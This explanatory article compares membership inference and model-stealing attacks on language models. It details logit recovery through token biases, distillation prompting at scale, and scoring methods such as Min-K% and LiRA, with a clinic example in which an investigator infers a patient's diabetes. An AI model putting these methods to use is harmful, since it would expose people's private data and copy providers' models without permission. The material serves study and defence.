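# Membership inference and model stealing attacks on language models: how they compare and how to defend against each

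## What the two attacks take, and the process they share

Membership inference and model stealing are attacks that an outsider can carry out by sending inputs to a machine-learning model and studying its outputs, without breaking into any system. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's note or a chapter of a novel, was in the model's training data. Model stealing, which many papers call model extraction, uses the outputs to copy the model or recover some of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without the owner's permission. Both attacks expose confidential information, but the information belongs to different people, and a provider can prevent one attack while remaining vulnerable to the other.

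The *target model* is the language model under attack. Outsiders reach it through an *interface*, either an API (a channel for other programs) or a chat product. An attacker with *black-box access* can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the parameters. A record is a *member* if it was in the training data and a *non-member* otherwise.

### How a language model produces its outputs

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For any sequence of tokens it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The service picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the computation as

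$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\cdot g(p))$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $g(p)$ is the hidden state, a list of numbers (often a few thousand) into which the earlier layers condense the prompt. The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by the hidden state yields one raw score per token, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

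Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, "insulin", "aspirin" and "rest", and gives them logits of 3, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Their logarithms, the *log-probabilities*, are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. The gaps between the log-probabilities equal the gaps between the logits, so anyone who sees all the log-probabilities knows the logits up to one added constant. Interfaces vary in how much they show, from text alone to log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens.

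Log-probabilities also give a score for a whole text, called the *loss*. It is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next, with the sign flipped, so it is low when the model gives the text's tokens high probability. Membership inference relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the training data.

### Membership inference as a game

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define the attack as a game between a challenger and an attacker:

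1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on tails, a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives the record, may query the model, and may draw more records from the population.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin fell.

In a second form of the same question, the coin decides before training whether one fixed record enters the training data. The attacker must then determine whether the model was trained on that record. In either form, members and non-members must come from the same population. Otherwise the attacker could win by noticing a difference in date or style, without learning anything about the training.

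Most attacks compute a score for the record and classify it as a member when the score passes a threshold. The simplest attack uses only the loss and treats a low loss as a sign of membership. But "Take two aspirin and rest" will have a low loss in almost any English model, whether or not it was in the training data. Stronger attacks therefore compare the target with a *reference model*, which the attacker trains or borrows to learn how a record scores when it was, or was not, in the training data.

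*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) says that playing the game in full is often impractical, because estimating an attack's success well at low error rates would require training too many models. Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually has one model, already trained, and has to find known members and non-members some other way.

### Error rates and AUC

An attack's *true positive rate* is the share of members it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of non-members it flags. If an attack flags 300 of 1,000 members and 10 of 1,000 non-members, the rates are 30% and 1%. A looser threshold would raise both. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) calls the two rates the attacker's power and error, and treats the threshold as a choice of how much error to tolerate.

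The *AUC* (area under the curve) summarizes the attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

AUC is a convenient summary, but it can be a very misleading measure of harm. In their 2021 paper, Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes real people and the second is useless. Carlini and colleagues also ran the loss attack on an image classifier, where it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, while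 among the 1% with the highest loss it was right every time. The attack could therefore reliably identify some non-members but not members, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it caught no members at all. Anyone who reads an AUC in a test result should also ask for the true positive rate at a low false positive rate.

### Model stealing as fitting a copy

Stealing involves no hidden coin. The attacker sends $N$ prompts $x_i$ to the target $M$, records the outputs $M(x_i)$, and trains a *copied model* $M'$ to reproduce them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, state the objective as

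$$M' = \arg\min_{M' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models that the attacker could train and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the copy's output lies from the target's. The attacker's query budget limits $N$. This is ordinary supervised training with the target's answers where human-written ones would normally stand. Engineers call training one model on another's outputs *distillation*, and many do it legitimately with models they own. Without the owner's permission it is stealing.

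Some model stealing attacks solve for parameters directly instead of training a copy. For under $20 in queries, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole matrix $\mathbf{W}$ of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation. The recovered matrix reveals each model's width, which OpenAI had kept secret, but it can't be used on its own to answer questions.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two aims a model thief can have. *Accuracy* is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on the task. *Fidelity* is the probability that the copy agrees with the target, on a chosen range of inputs and by a chosen measure of similarity. The aims conflict wherever the target makes mistakes. If a medical chatbot overlooks a drug interaction, a faithful copy must overlook it too, even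 though this makes the copy less accurate. Economic theft mainly requires accuracy. Fidelity matters more for what Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the copy to prepare other attacks on the original.

Functional equivalence is the highest degree of fidelity, where the copy and the target agree on every possible input. (The 2024 paper on OpenAI's models uses "fidelity" to mean functional equivalence, so a paper that reports fidelity may mean either one.) Even a functionally equivalent copy does not reveal the target's original parameters. In a common type of network, doubling the parameters that feed a unit and halving those that carry its output onward leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so queries cannot distinguish the two versions.

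In practice, copies made by training fall short of the limit. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two models are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even with both sets of parameters, so there is no known efficient method that always works. A fidelity figure for a language model is therefore agreement on some sample of prompts under some measure of similarity, and it means little unless the tester states both.

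### One clinic, attacked both ways

Zhao and colleagues divide model stealing into generating queries, collecting responses and training a copy of the model. Membership inference follows the same sequence, except that the last step is analysing the outputs.

A diabetes clinic might fine-tune a general language model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset, such as 20,000 of the clinic's notes and patient letters, and offer the result as a chatbot whose API returns log-probabilities. Leaks are a particular concern with fine-tuning. *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2023) points out that fine-tuning data are more likely to be private, and that large models are least likely to forget the last examples in their training.

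An insurance investigator has a letter in which an applicant complains of tiredness, and suspects that the applicant is a patient of the clinic. The investigator queries the chatbot with the letter and a few dozen similar letters from people with no link to the clinic, and collects the log-probabilities of each letter's tokens as outputs. The investigator then analyzes these outputs by comparing each letter's loss under the chatbot with its loss under a reference model that never saw the clinic's data. If the applicant's letter has a much lower loss under the chatbot than under the reference model, and the other letters show no such gap, the applicant's letter was probably in the training data. The investigator then has good reason to think that the applicant has diabetes, which the letter never mentioned.

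A rival firm copies the clinic's chatbot without using any patient's letters. It writes 50,000 questions about diet, dosage and symptoms, collects the chatbot's answers, and fine-tunes an openly available model on the pairs. It then measures the copy's accuracy by asking doctors to grade its advice, or its fidelity by counting how often that advice matches the original chatbot's.

| | Membership inference | Model stealing |
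|---|---|---|
| Asset taken | A fact about the training data: whether one record is in it | The model's abilities, or some of its parameters |
| Party harmed | The person whom the record describes, or the holder of rights in the text | The provider that paid to build the model |
| Form of the result | A yes or no about one record, with a probability or score | A working copied model, or a matrix of parameters |
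| What the attacker must hold beforehand | The record itself; usually also similar records or a reference model | Prompts that cover the task, money for queries and, for a working copy, a model to train; no training record |

The row on who suffers matters most when a provider sets priorities. The clinic loses its investment if the rival succeeds, but if the investigator succeeds, the patient is harmed by information the clinic let out. A provider therefore has a commercial reason to guard against model stealing, while its reason to guard against membership inference may have to come from law or conscience.

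People can also use membership inference against the provider for good reasons. According to the 2021 paper by Carlini and colleagues, it is by far the most common technique for auditing how well a model protects its training data. A novelist who suspects that a company trained a model on her book can use it to test whether the book was in the training data. A provider that hides log-probabilities to hinder model stealing also makes her test harder.

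### Where the attacks come from, and how security catalogues file them

Both attacks first appeared in machine learning in the autumn of 2016, and both targeted cloud services that trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries for a fee.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models using the precise confidence values that prediction services returned with each answer. A logistic regression is a simple model with $d$ inputs and $d+1$ unknown parameters. Each answer gives one equation, so $d+1$ random queries are normally enough to solve for all the parameters. They tested the attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a digit-recognition model in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. When they assumed that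 the service returned only labels, the attacks still worked but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Membership inference began in genomics. Homer and colleagues showed that published statistics could reveal whether a given person's genome was in the pooled data, as Wu and Cao (2025) recount in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to trained models in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They built "shadow models", reference models whose training data they knew, and trained a classifier to recognise how such models respond to members and non-members. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. On hospital discharge data from Texas, it exceeded 70%. Both 2016 papers targeted small models that sorted inputs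 into fixed classes, so their results show that the attacks are possible but are little guide to how well they would work on a large language model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes both attacks as "privacy compromises". It gives membership inference the identifier NISTAML.033 and model extraction NISTAML.031. A footnote explains that "privacy" here covers the loss of confidential information about a model. The index lists model extraction only under predictive AI, although the text counts it among the attacks that also apply to generative systems. According to the same document, differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what training produces, protects against membership inference but guarantees nothing against model extraction. ATLAS,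 the catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE, has also grouped the two, as forms of exfiltration through a model's inference API.

### Two neighbouring attacks

Researchers also use the word "extraction" for a third attack, *training-data extraction*, in which the attacker gets the model to write out passages of its training text verbatim. Smith and colleagues separate this from both membership inference and model extraction, and NIST gives it its own identifier, NISTAML.038, but Zhao and colleagues count it as a kind of model extraction. In membership inference the attacker already has a text and learns whether the model was trained on it, whereas training-data extraction gives the attacker text they had never seen. An attacker extracting training data still needs some way to tell real training text from plausible invention, and a membership test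 is one way to do that.

Stealing the weight files, which store the model's parameters, requires no queries. Anyone who gets them, by breaking into a server or through an insider's leak, has the exact model, which querying cannot provide. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online in 2023. Providers guard against such theft with access controls and ordinary computer security. Limiting what the interface returns does not help.

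## Choosing the queries and collecting the outputs

Membership inference starts from a fixed text and model stealing does not, so the two attacks differ from the first query.

### What to ask

The investigator in the clinic example holds one letter. They can send the chatbot the whole letter, send the first half to see whether it continues with the second, or send slightly reworded versions to see whether the original scores better. They can also ask about the letter's contents. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to write four multiple-choice questions about each candidate text and counted how many the target answered correctly. Plain questions worked best. On a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7b and a set of film and television records, they gave an AUC of 0.820, which fell to 0.720 when GPT-4 rewrote the questions with extra context. Questions about words also did better than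 questions about numbers (0.880 against 0.755). A useful question has an answer that general knowledge can't supply, since any model could guess, for example, that a diabetic patient complains of tiredness.

For model stealing, Zhao and colleagues distinguish broad querying, which samples many kinds of input to copy a model's general behaviour, from targeted querying, which aims to copy one ability. The rival firm's questions to the clinic's chatbot are targeted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several ways to build such prompts in its *Issue Brief* (2026). An attacker can pose hard science problems and ask for the working, give the target a chain of reasoning to correct, or ask it to grade an answer and explain the grade.

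Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate version of a prompt the company saw repeatedly, which tells its model Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning. A single request like this looks ordinary, but Anthropic says that variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some attackers also had Claude write new tasks for training their own models.

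The content of the prompts hardly matters when the aim is to find a model's width. Carlini and colleagues used random prompts, because the calculation only requires prompts that produce enough different hidden states.

### What each level of access permits

Membership inference benefits most from probabilities for text that the attacker supplies, while distillation benefits most from long, well-reasoned answers. The same interface can therefore help one attack and hinder the other.

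| What the interface returns | What membership inference can do | What model stealing can do |
|---|---|---|
| All logits for the next token | Compute the exact loss of any text | Recover the width and the final matrix; train a copy on full probabilities |
| The top few log-probabilities, with an option to bias tokens | Rebuild the loss of any text, one token at a time | Recover the logits a few per query, then proceed as above |
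| Log-probabilities for text the user supplies | Compute the loss of any text in one pass | Train a copy; in principle, recover logits one chosen token at a time |
| Generated text only | Use indirect tests, such as quizzes and completions | Train a copy on questions and answers |
| Generated text with visible reasoning | Use the same indirect tests, with more text in which memorised details might surface | Train a better copy, on the working as well as the answers |

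Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all logits, and treated that level as a starting point for the next one. A token bias is a number that the user adds to a token's logit before the softmax, usually to encourage or ban a word. An attacker can use it to bring hidden logits into view. Suppose the most probable token is $R$ and the attacker wants the logit $z_i$ of some token far down the list. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$, which pushes it into the visible few, and reads the log-probabilities $y_i$ and $y_R$. Softmax subtracts the same amount from both, so

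$$z_i - z_R = (y_i - B) - y_R$$

In the toy model with logits of 3 for "insulin", 2 for "aspirin" and 0 for "rest", an interface that shows only the top two tokens omits "rest". Adding a bias of 10 to the logit of "rest" makes the interface return log-probabilities of about −0.001 for "rest" and −7.001 for "insulin". The difference is 7, and subtracting the bias leaves −3, which is the original logit of "rest" minus that of "insulin".

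When an interface returns five log-probabilities, one serves as the reference and each query reveals four logits. If the interface hides the log-probabilities but still lets users set biases, the attack still works but needs more queries. The attacker adjusts the biases until a different token just becomes the model's top choice, and the bias at that point gives the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when five log-probabilities are available.

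The bias option also helps with membership inference. The investigator can send the letter's opening words, read the top token's log-probability, then repeat the query with a bias on the token that comes next in the letter. This takes at most two queries per token, or up to 400 for a letter of 200 tokens. It works well only if the service continues raw text. A chat service treats the opening words as a message and begins a reply, which distorts the score.

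### Why generated text does not give the standard membership score

In symbols, the loss of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each term uses the probability of a token that the letter's writer chose. A service that returns only generated text doesn't provide these probabilities. Even if it also returned log-probabilities for the generated tokens, they would apply to the chatbot's reply ("I'm sorry you've been feeling tired"), not the letter. Asking the chatbot to repeat the letter doesn't help either, since copying from a prompt is easy whether or not the text was in the training data.

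The investigator also cannot wait for the model to generate the letter by chance. A model with an average loss of 2 per token on a 200-token letter would generate it with probability $e^{-400}$, or about 1 in $10^{174}$. Estimating each token's probability separately takes far fewer samples, but a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 still takes thousands of samples to measure, and the letter has 200 tokens.

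OpenAI's API once let users retrieve a prompt's log-probabilities through its "echo" option, but OpenAI blocked this in 2023. Chen and colleagues say they designed their quiz partly because such probabilities are hard to obtain. The quiz averaged an AUC of 0.873 across six models, but they had fine-tuned those models on the member texts, so the result is weak evidence of how well the quiz would detect texts from a model's much larger original training set.

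### What the main interfaces return in late 2026

The leading services now mostly return only text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out log-probabilities and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) unless the user sets reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models listed, don't offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they may still return some log-probabilities.

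Older models give an idea of what to expect. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. All four returned a log-probability for each generated token, but on three, any request for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 could return 20 alternatives. In May 2026, OpenAI's Chat Completions reference still listed a token-bias option, though it may not work on every model.

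Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets programs written for OpenAI's service call Claude. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and token bias, and it always returns an empty log-probability field. It raises no error, so a tester who checks only that the request succeeded could wrongly think the log-probabilities had been measured. Anthropic's native API can also return a summary of the model's reasoning, which falls between the last two levels of the table.

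It is harder to establish whether Google's models return log-probabilities. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of its developer forum reported that log-probabilities had stopped working overnight. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found the same problem on newer models, and an unsigned reply said that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Users disagreed about whether Gemini 2.5 still did. The June 2026 version of Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still listed the log-probability fields. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026, and the forum reply does not cover it. Anyone planning a test should send a few trial requests before relying on the documentation.

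A provider testing its own service can score texts directly on the model, even if its interface hides log-probabilities. It should run the membership test both directly and through the interface, because the direct result shows what would leak if someone later restored the log-probability option.

### Query and compute budgets

| Task | Queries to the target | Work done offline |
|---|---|---|
| Simple loss test | One scored pass per candidate | Almost none |
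| Multiple-choice test | Four questions per candidate | Another model writes the questions |
| Strong membership test | One scored pass per candidate | Training reference models |
| Width of a 2,048-dimensional model, from full logits | Slightly more than 2,048 logit vectors | A short matrix calculation |
| The same width, from five log-probabilities and a bias | Fewer than 4 million, for about $2 | A short matrix calculation |
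| Distillation at the scale Anthropic reported | Over 150,000 to over 13 million exchanges per campaign | Training the copy |

The two rows on width differ so much because a restricted interface reveals only four logits per query. The attacker needs logits for only slightly more than 2,048 tokens rather than the whole vocabulary, but collecting them for slightly more than 2,048 prompts still takes about a million queries. Carlini and colleagues spent the $2 on OpenAI's babbage. The same measurement cost them $200 on one version of GPT-3.5 and $800 on another.

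Anthropic attributes over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The counts are Anthropic's own, and the three laboratories are its competitors. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate user might also reach. Some accounts must have been far busier, because Anthropic says Moonshot sent over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, an average of thousands each. These campaigns suggest that copying a leading model's hardest skills still takes a great many queries, although Zhao and colleagues describe a trend towards fewer, better-chosen ones.

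The investigator, by contrast, needs a few dozen scored passes, one for the letter and one for each comparison letter. A query cap that would severely limit the rival firm would not hinder the investigator.

Membership inference can become expensive offline because each reference model the investigator trains needs its own training run. For the clinic's chatbot, that means fine-tuning an open model on similar letters perhaps a dozen times, which is affordable, and the investigator can reuse those models to test other candidates. Only a few large companies could repeat the original training of a leading model even once, so testers of such models have to use an existing model as the reference and accept a poorer match.

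Collecting a model's outputs and training a copy on them are both expensive. The Frontier Model Forum says the copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, a claim that also supports its case for export controls.

### Noise in the collected outputs

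A service usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Repetition averages this out, slowly. If a chatbot answers a quiz question correctly with probability $p$, the share of correct answers over $k$ independent repeats has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

For $p = 0.7$, the error is about 14 percentage points after 10 repeats and 4.6 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many queries. Testers once avoided many of these repeats by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most probable token nearly every time. Through Anthropic's compatibility layer, newer Claude models don't accept temperatures below 1, and each request returns only one answer, so 100 repeats require 100 requests.

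If a model happens to guess the right answer to a question, repeating that question cannot correct for the luck. Chen and colleagues classed a text as a member if the target model answered at least two of its four questions correctly. A model guessing at random among four options would pass that test for 26% of the texts it had never seen. With 20 different questions and the same pass mark of half, the figure drops to about 1.4%. A tester with a fixed number of queries should therefore ask new questions before repeating old ones.

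Random sampling does less harm to distillation because each answer is a fair example of how the target behaves, and training averages over thousands of them. Attacks on parameters are more easily disrupted because they depend on small numerical differences. Carlini and colleagues devised a variant that should in theory have extracted five logits per query instead of four, but the calculation was unstable, so the variant needed more queries per logit and recovered the logits less precisely.

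Sending more queries does not average out the effect of a silent model update. If the provider replaces the model after the investigator has scored the applicant's letter but before they score the comparison letters, any gap between the scores may reflect the replacement. The investigator can alternate the applicant's letter with the others and resend a few fixed prompts throughout, since a sudden shift in those results would reveal the update. An update during a width measurement can make the model look too wide, because the logit vectors then come from two different matrices. A new model may benefit someone distilling the provider's models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

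System prompts, the instructions that a provider places ahead of the user's input, also shift the results, and repeating the queries doesn't remove the shift. A prompt about diabetes care makes every diabetes letter more probable, including letters that were never in the training data. The reference model has no such prompt, so comparing the two models may make the applicant's letter look like training data even if it wasn't. Comparison letters on the same subject show how much of the gap between the models comes from the prompt. A copy trained on the chatbot's answers will pick up the prompt's effects, such as a cautious tone or a refusal to discuss dosage, along with the model's own behavior. A constant system prompt doesn't interfere with measuring the model's width, because the prompt doesn't change the final matrix.

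## Deciding from the outputs whether a text was in the training data

Each training step adjusts the parameters so that the model gives slightly more probability to the text it is processing. When the clinic fine-tunes its chatbot on the applicant's letter, the model's loss on that letter falls. Later steps on other people's letters partly reverse this drop, and membership inference attacks try to detect what remains of it.

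The remaining trace is usually small compared with the differences between texts. A standard appointment letter might have a loss of 0.9 in a model that never trained on it, because every clinic sends nearly the same letter, while a patient's misspelt account of a bad week might have a loss of 3.5 in a model that trained on it twice. A tester who judges by loss alone will wrongly call the letter a member and the patient's account a non-member. Better scores measure the gap between a text's actual loss and an estimate of what its loss would have been if the model had not trained on it.

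### Scores from the target model alone

Many papers report the average loss $L(x)$ as perplexity, which is $e^{L(x)}$ and ranks texts in the same order.

One correction divides the loss by the text's compressed length:

$$S_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{L(x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the text's size in bytes after compression with the program zlib. As with the loss, a low score suggests membership. Zlib shortens text by finding repeated strings, so a repetitive text has a small $Z$ and looks less like a member than its loss alone would suggest. But zlib has no model of English, so it can't correct for the low loss of a stock phrase like "Take two aspirin and rest", which has no repetition. $Z$ also grows with length while $L$ is an average, so testers should compare texts of similar length.

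Another correction compares the text with altered copies of itself, called neighbours:

$$S_{\text{nb}}(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The attacker makes each neighbour $\tilde{x}_i$ through small edits such as deleting words or changing capital letters. A predictable subject lowers the loss of every version, so its effect largely cancels out. If the applicant's letter has a loss of 2.2 and its neighbours average 2.6, the score is 2.2 − 2.6 = −0.4. Edits tend to make any text clumsier, so unseen letters will often score below zero too. The investigator needs the comparison letters to see how far below zero is normal. Wu and Cao add that it is hard to keep the edits consistent.

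Min-K% uses only the tokens that the model found least likely:

$$S_{\text{Min-}K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|m(x)|}\sum_{t\in m(x)} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The set $m(x)$ holds the $K\%$ of tokens with the lowest log-probabilities, and $x_{<t}$ means the tokens before $x_t$. The method relies on unseen text usually containing a few very unlikely tokens, which training on the text makes more likely. Suppose eight of a note's ten tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5, and the other two, a street name and a misspelling, have −6 and −8. The loss is 1.8 and, with $K = 20$, the Min-K% score is −7. If training on the note raises the two rare tokens to −4 and −5, the loss falls by only 0.5 but the Min-K% score rises by 2.5. The tester has to choose $K$ in advance, and a score based on so few tokens is noisier than the loss.

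Min-K%++ first adjusts each token's log-probability for how uncertain the model was at that point:

$$s_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its own probability. The final score is the average of the lowest $K\%$ of the $s_t$ values. In the toy model that gives "insulin", "aspirin" and "rest" log-probabilities of −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, the mean is −0.71 and the standard deviation is 0.67. "Rest" therefore scores −3.96, which means it is very surprising. Where the mean was −3.35, a token with the same log-probability would score 0. The adjustment requires the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, so the output of an interface that shows only the top few is not enough to compute it directly.

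### Comparing the target with a reference model

A reference model gives a more direct estimate of how predictable the text would have been anyway. The attacker divides the probability that the target $\theta$ gives the whole text by the probability that the reference $\theta_r$ gives it:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_{\theta_r}(x)}, \qquad \log \Lambda(x) = n\,\big(L_{\theta_r}(x) - L_\theta(x)\big)$$

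where $n$ is the number of tokens. Some attacks use the difference or the quotient of the two average losses instead. "Take two aspirin and rest" has a low loss under both models, so it no longer looks like a member.

The reference model should resemble the target model in every way except that it wasn't trained on the record. Wu and Cao note that attackers struggle to find data that is similar to the target's training data but doesn't overlap with it. Some attackers build the reference from the target's own outputs instead. If they use an existing model as the reference, it may have been trained on the same public web page as the target, which would shrink the gap between the two models and make the target's training on that page harder to detect.

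The ratio is not the odds of membership. If the applicant's letter has 200 tokens and its average loss per token is 2.2 under the chatbot and 2.5 under the reference, then $\log\Lambda$ is 60 and the ratio is about $10^{26}$. But the chatbot trained on 20,000 documents about diabetes, so it would predict almost any diabetes letter better than a general model does. The investigator still needs to know how large the gap in loss usually is for letters in the training data and for letters outside it.

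### The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), step by step

LiRA, from the 2021 paper by Carlini and colleagues that defined the membership game, measures this by training models both with and without the record. The investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Collect a pool of letters like the clinic's, and add the applicant's letter.
2. Fine-tune many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will train on the applicant's letter.
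3. Compute the letter's loss under every reference model.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the losses from models that trained on the letter, $p_{\text{in}}$, and another to the losses from models that did not, $p_{\text{out}}$.
5. Compute the letter's loss $\ell$ under the chatbot.
6. Divide the height of the first curve at $\ell$ by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda_{\text{LiRA}}(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}$$

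Suppose the letter's loss averages 2.1 in models trained with it and 2.5 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The chatbot gives 2.2. That is half a standard deviation above the first mean and one and a half below the second, so

$$\Lambda_{\text{LiRA}} = \frac{e^{-0.5^2/2}}{e^{-1.5^2/2}} = e^{1.125-0.125} = e \approx 2.7$$

If the investigator initially thought membership was as likely as not, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2.7:1, a probability of about 73%. If the applicant initially had only a 1% chance of being a patient, the same result raises the probability to just 2.7%. A lower loss would be much stronger evidence, because in this example every further drop of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by $e$. A loss of 1.9 would give a ratio of about 55.

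The method also handles stock phrases, which have a low loss even in models that weren't trained on them. If "Take two aspirin and rest" has an average loss of 0.90 in models trained with it and 0.92 in models trained without it, a loss of 0.90 gives a ratio of about 1.005, so the low loss is almost no evidence of membership.

Training new models for every candidate takes a lot of compute, so LiRA also has an *offline* version that uses only models trained without the record. It estimates how often such models produce a loss as low as the target's. In the example they do so 6.7% of the time, so the score is 1 − 0.067, or about 0.93. This is not a 93% probability of membership, because the attacker has not measured how models trained on the letter behave.

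### How well LiRA works on pre-trained models

Until recently nobody knew whether attacks on large language models did poorly because the attacks were weak or because the models left no usable trace of their training texts. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, investigated this by training over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a public collection of web text. For each attack they drew a pool of texts, trained every model on a random half and, in nearly all experiments, used 128 reference models. The attacker knew the target's architecture, its training recipe and a pool containing its entire training set, which is more than any outsider knows about a commercial model.

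To match normal practice, the researchers trained each model for one pass through its data (one *epoch*), with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly estimated to make the best use of a computing budget.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
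| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7. If every record behaved like the letter in the worked example, the AUC would be about 0.92. It would fall to 0.7 if the gap between the two means shrank from 0.4 to about 0.15.

Hayes and colleagues had expected similar results at every model size, because the training data grew in proportion to the model. They suggest that small differences between training runs, or the choice of 20 tokens per parameter, may explain the irregular pattern. When they fixed the training set at about 8.3 million texts, larger models leaked more, with the true positive rate at fixed false positive rates rising steadily with size. To judge the risk, a tester therefore needs to know how much data a model trained on as well as its size.

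Repeating the training data made a large difference. A 44-million-parameter model that trained once on its full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620. When the same kind of model trained twice on half the data, processing the same number of tokens, the AUC rose to 0.744, which is why limiting repetition can serve as a defence. At the lowest false positive rates, however, the attack did slightly worse after the second pass than after the first. An auditor who looked only at AUC would therefore overestimate how many people's texts the repetition made it possible to identify confidently as training data. Near-duplicate texts mattered much less, at least in a mild test where removing about 4% of C4 as duplicates changed the AUC only from 0.683 to 0.680.

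Extra reference models helped less and less. Going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, from 8 to 64 by another 7.6%, and from 128 to 256 by only 0.2%. Attackers who can't afford that many have an alternative in RMIA, the method from *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. It computes how much better the target predicts the text than the reference models do on average, then compares that advantage with the advantage for other texts $z$ from a population $\mathcal{Z}$:

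$$\alpha(x) = \frac{f_\theta(x)}{\operatorname{mean}_{\phi} f_\phi(x)}, \qquad \Lambda_{\text{RMIA}}(x) = \text{share of } z \in \mathcal{Z} \text{ with } \frac{\alpha(x)}{\alpha(z)} \ge \gamma$$

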